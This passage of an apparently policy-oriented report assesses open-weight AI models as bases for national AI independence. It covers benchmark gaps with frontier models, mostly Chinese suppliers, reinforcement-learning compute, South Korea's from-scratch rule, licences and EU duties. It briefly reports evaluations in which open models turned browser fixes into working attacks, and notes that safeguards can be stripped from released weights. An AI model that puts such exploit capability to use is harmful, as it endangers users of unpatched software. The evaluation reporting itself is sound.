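The 12-point gap came almost entirely from four tests.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
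|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions in many subjects) | 10% | 68 | 37 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks with software) | 15% | 59 | 34 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | 15% | 46 | 28 at most |
| CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | 10% | 61 | 45 |

The weighted differences add up to at least 11 of the 12 points. The other half of the index covers office work, factual recall and command-line tasks, and the two models were almost level there overall. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on the command-line test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. A ministry that wants help with documents could therefore do nearly as well with K3.1 Pro as with Opus 5.5, but a research institute would give up a lot of performance by choosing K3.1 Pro. Mistral Large 4 is also uneven, scoring 40.6 on knowledge work and 13.0 on science.

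The gap is barely noticeable in ordinary conversation. In late November, the best open model in Arena's blind votes was 39 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. On Arena's scale, that means users would prefer Gemini's answer about 56% of the time.

The most careful measurements of the lag in a single field come from cyber security. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a software flaw, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

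The seven-month figure comes from longer tasks. In one simulated company network, a model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and on average got only as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the network. AISI calls the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The pattern is still plausible, since small differences in reliability at each step compound over 32 steps.

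Later results don't show the cyber gap closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, evaluated Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading US models at turning browser flaws into working attacks.

### Who supplies the bases

Nearly all the leading suppliers are Chinese. The table lists each company's highest-placed model among the first twelve entries in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* as of 20 November. The last column gives the model's score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which tracks capability over time.

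| Supplier | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 341 |
| Tencent | Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 327 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash (October) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 324 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 323 |
| InclusionAI (Ant Group) | Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 billion | 25 billion | 322 |
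| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 321 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 6 billion | 320 |
| StepFun | Step 5 Preview | 600 billion | 27 billion | 318 |
| MiniMax | M3.1-Flash | 428 billion | 23 billion | 318 |

A country would still have a supply of open base models if one of the nine competing companies stopped releasing weights. If that company were the developer of K3.1 Pro, however, the country would lose the top of the range, because K3.1 Pro scores 14 points above the next-best model. The remaining models are within 9 points of one another. All nine companies are also under the authority of the same government.

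No American or European model is among those twelve entries. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, well below Kimi K2.6's 151.6. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and much of their training data, which helps developers who need to mix old training data with new. Reflection AI, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open frontier models. In Europe, Mistral released the weights of Large 4 this autumn, but the model scores 20 points below K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index.

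### Pure bases and models that have already had their reinforcement learning

A strong open model isn't always a good base, because some companies publish only the post-trained version and not the pretrained model it was built from.

| Supplier | A pure base it has published |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5-Air-Base |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-8B-Base, but no base for Qwen3-32B |
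| Moonshot | Kimi-K2-Base |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash-Base |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3, base version |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Nano, base version |
| OpenAI | None for GPT-OSS |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a company that published a base for one model may not do so for the next. A company can also divide a release by size, as Alibaba did with Qwen3 when it published the small bases and withheld a larger one.

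Outsiders gain less from training a finished model because its maker has already made the easy improvements. If a base model solves a typical training problem half the time, almost every group of 16 rollouts contains both successes and failures, which GRPO needs in order to learn. If the maker has already raised the success rate to 98%, only 28% of groups contain a failure, and GRPO learns nothing from the rest. The outside team has to find harder problems, as Cursor did for Composer 2.5.

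Continued pretraining on a finished model also risks undoing what the maker added. The Swallow team improved GPT-OSS without this loss, so starting from a finished model can work, but a mistake does more damage than it would with a base model.

### Running reinforcement learning on a trillion parameters

Training a large base model takes a lot of memory. With the usual optimizer, each parameter needs about 16 bytes: 2 for its value, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the value and two running averages. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 terabytes for the training state alone, or the memory of about 200 H100s at 80 gigabytes each.

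The system also needs at least one more copy of the model to generate rollouts. Artificial Analysis puts the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 at about 1.5 terabytes in 16-bit form, which would fill 19 H100s. Kimi K2.5 is larger, with a trillion parameters, but Artificial Analysis puts its released 4-bit version at about 595 gigabytes, which just fits on eight H100s.

The last column below estimates how many training steps the yardstick cluster could run in a month. The estimate scales INTELLECT-3's 200 GPU-hours per step by active parameters.

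| Base | H100s for training state | H100s per 16-bit rollout copy | Steps in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air-Base (106B) | 22 | 3 | 3,600 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (180B) | 36 | 5 | 7,200 |
| GLM-5.3 (753B) | 151 | 19 | 1,080 |
| Kimi K2.5 (1.04T) | 208 | 26 | 1,350 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8T) | 560 | 70 | 415 |

The actual number of steps would be lower, because a larger model spends more time passing data between chips, and training also needs memory for intermediate results. Even so, 1,000 H100s are enough for reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.5. K3.1 Pro is close to the limit of what they can handle. Its training state would take up more than half the cluster and leave room for at most six rollout copies, whereas Prime Intellect used nearly three chips for rollouts for every one that updated the model. Newer chips with more memory would ease this, since the same training state needs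 only about 320 H200s.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the base model and trains only small added matrices, which removes most of the 16 bytes of memory needed per parameter. Researchers at the American company Thinking Machines reported in 2025 that LoRA matched full training in their reinforcement-learning experiments. It is less suited to training on a trillion tokens of new text, because the small matrices can hold only a limited amount of new knowledge.

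A team with 1,000 chips may do better with a smaller base. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 320 on the Progress Index, while its larger Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, scores 318. The smaller model probably stores fewer facts, which would matter for a language or legal system that the pretraining data hardly covered.

### South Korea's from-scratch rule

South Korea has tried to avoid dependence on foreign base models by requiring developers that receive public support to train their models from scratch. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams for a national foundation-model project: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and NC AI. In January 2026, critics accused three of the teams of using Chinese work.

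- **Upstage.** The head of another Korean start-up, Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B came from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, because certain parameters in the two models were almost identical by a measure called cosine similarity. Upstage opened its training logs and intermediate checkpoints to outside experts, and the accuser apologized.
- **Naver.** Developers found that the part of Naver's model that processes images closely matched the one in Alibaba's Qwen. Naver confirmed that it had used this component. It called it a standard part chosen for compatibility, and said the language model at the core was its own.
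- **SK Telecom.** Critics pointed to similarities between the company's A.X K1 and DeepSeek's V3. SK Telecom replied that the similarities were in the code for running the model, and that it had trained the parameters from scratch.

The evidence against Upstage was weak for a mathematical reason. The parameters in question rescale signals inside each layer, and in most models they start at 1 and stay near it. For two unrelated lists of numbers with mean m and standard deviation s, cosine similarity is about

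m² / (m² + s²)

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the result is 0.99, so two models with nothing in common would look almost the same.

The ministry dropped Naver and NC AI that month. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports that Naver's Qwen components had failed the project's independence requirements, and that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced to the next stage in August. The programme has received about 200 billion won, or $151 million.

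In practice, the rule allows a team to copy a published design but not trained parameters. Compliance is fairly easy to check, which helps in a public competition. But the rule excluded Naver over one component and doesn't stop a team from distilling foreign models, as MBZUAI did.

Outside the programme, Korean developers have instead turned to building on existing models. According to Moon, a study published in October by Choi Seong-jin of Hanyang University counted 1,845 models that Korea-linked accounts had derived from existing ones and uploaded to Hugging Face between January and August.

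| Origin of the base | Share of Korean derivatives in 2026 |
|---|---|
| China | 49.3% |
| United States | 35.9% |
| South Korea | 14.9% |

The Chinese share rose from 1.2% in 2023 to 22% in 2025. Qwen alone was the base for 864 of the models, five times as many as LG's Exaone, the most popular Korean base. The study counts uploads, so a student's experiment counts the same as a bank's customer-service model, and one developer can upload many variants. The counts are therefore better evidence of what developers find convenient than of which models are used across the Korean economy. Still, Korean teams had published their own open models, and most developers chose Qwen or an American base instead.

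### Does a downloaded model make a country independent?

Once a country has downloaded a model, the maker can't change that copy, raise its price or switch it off. AISI notes that copies can keep circulating on private systems whatever the maker later decides. This protects the country much better than a contract with a closed provider would. A government that wants to run a tax helpline for the next five years could reasonably consider itself independent of the maker.

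The maker can still withhold its next model, and a country left with the old base would quickly fall behind. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro the following April, or about 13 points a year. At that rate, a country whose base was 8 points behind when supplies stopped would be 21 behind a year later, roughly the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It could recover some of that through its own post-training or pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about six months on the yardstick cluster. But if Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on 20 trillion tokens, pretraining alone took over 10²⁵ FLOP, and the same cluster would need a year.

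Money is the more likely reason for a company to stop releasing open models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term prospects of open models as more a question of economics than of ability. It expects companies to use open models increasingly for repetitive tasks, which would bring investment in efficient models for particular fields. Those models would be useful to many countries but wouldn't replace a broad frontier base. The article also suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users.

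Security concerns could also end the supply of open bases, and the risk grows as open models improve. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Nobody can withdraw such a model after its release, and anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards. Governments therefore have the most reason to block the release of the bases that would bring a country nearest to the frontier.

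The US government has so far mostly not restricted open weights. A January 2025 export rule, which the Trump administration withdrew that May, would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published weights. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks did not appear to cover open models. US action against distillation could still weaken Chinese releases indirectly. China could also add model weights to its list of restricted technology exports, as it did in 2020 with recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

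### Licences and the European rule for modifiers

Most leading open models carry permissive licences. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. OpenAI released GPT-OSS under the similar Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences require developers who redistribute a model to keep the licence notice, which Rakuten at first failed to do.

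Some licences impose further conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires the names of derived models to begin with "Llama", and it doesn't grant rights in the multimodal models to companies based in the European Union. A derived model generally remains subject to its base's terms, so a ministry should read them before training. Later versions can have different terms, but a copy already downloaded keeps its original licence.

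A developer that offers its modified model in the EU may also take on legal duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, it becomes the provider of a general-purpose AI model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. It must then document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, but only for the part it changed. The base figures in this table are Epoch AI's estimates, and the modification figures are the estimates given earlier.

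| Modification | Compute (FLOP) | A third of the base's compute | Provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining of GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| A full month on the yardstick cluster, starting from DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Just under |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5, cautious estimate | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

Most national projects would stay under the limit, but it applies only if they know or can estimate how much compute went into the base model. Otherwise the guidelines set a fixed limit of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ if the base model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The yardstick cluster would reach the lower limit in about a day, and humain-m3's Arabic training probably used four times that amount. A supplier that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with legal duties they would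 otherwise have avoided.
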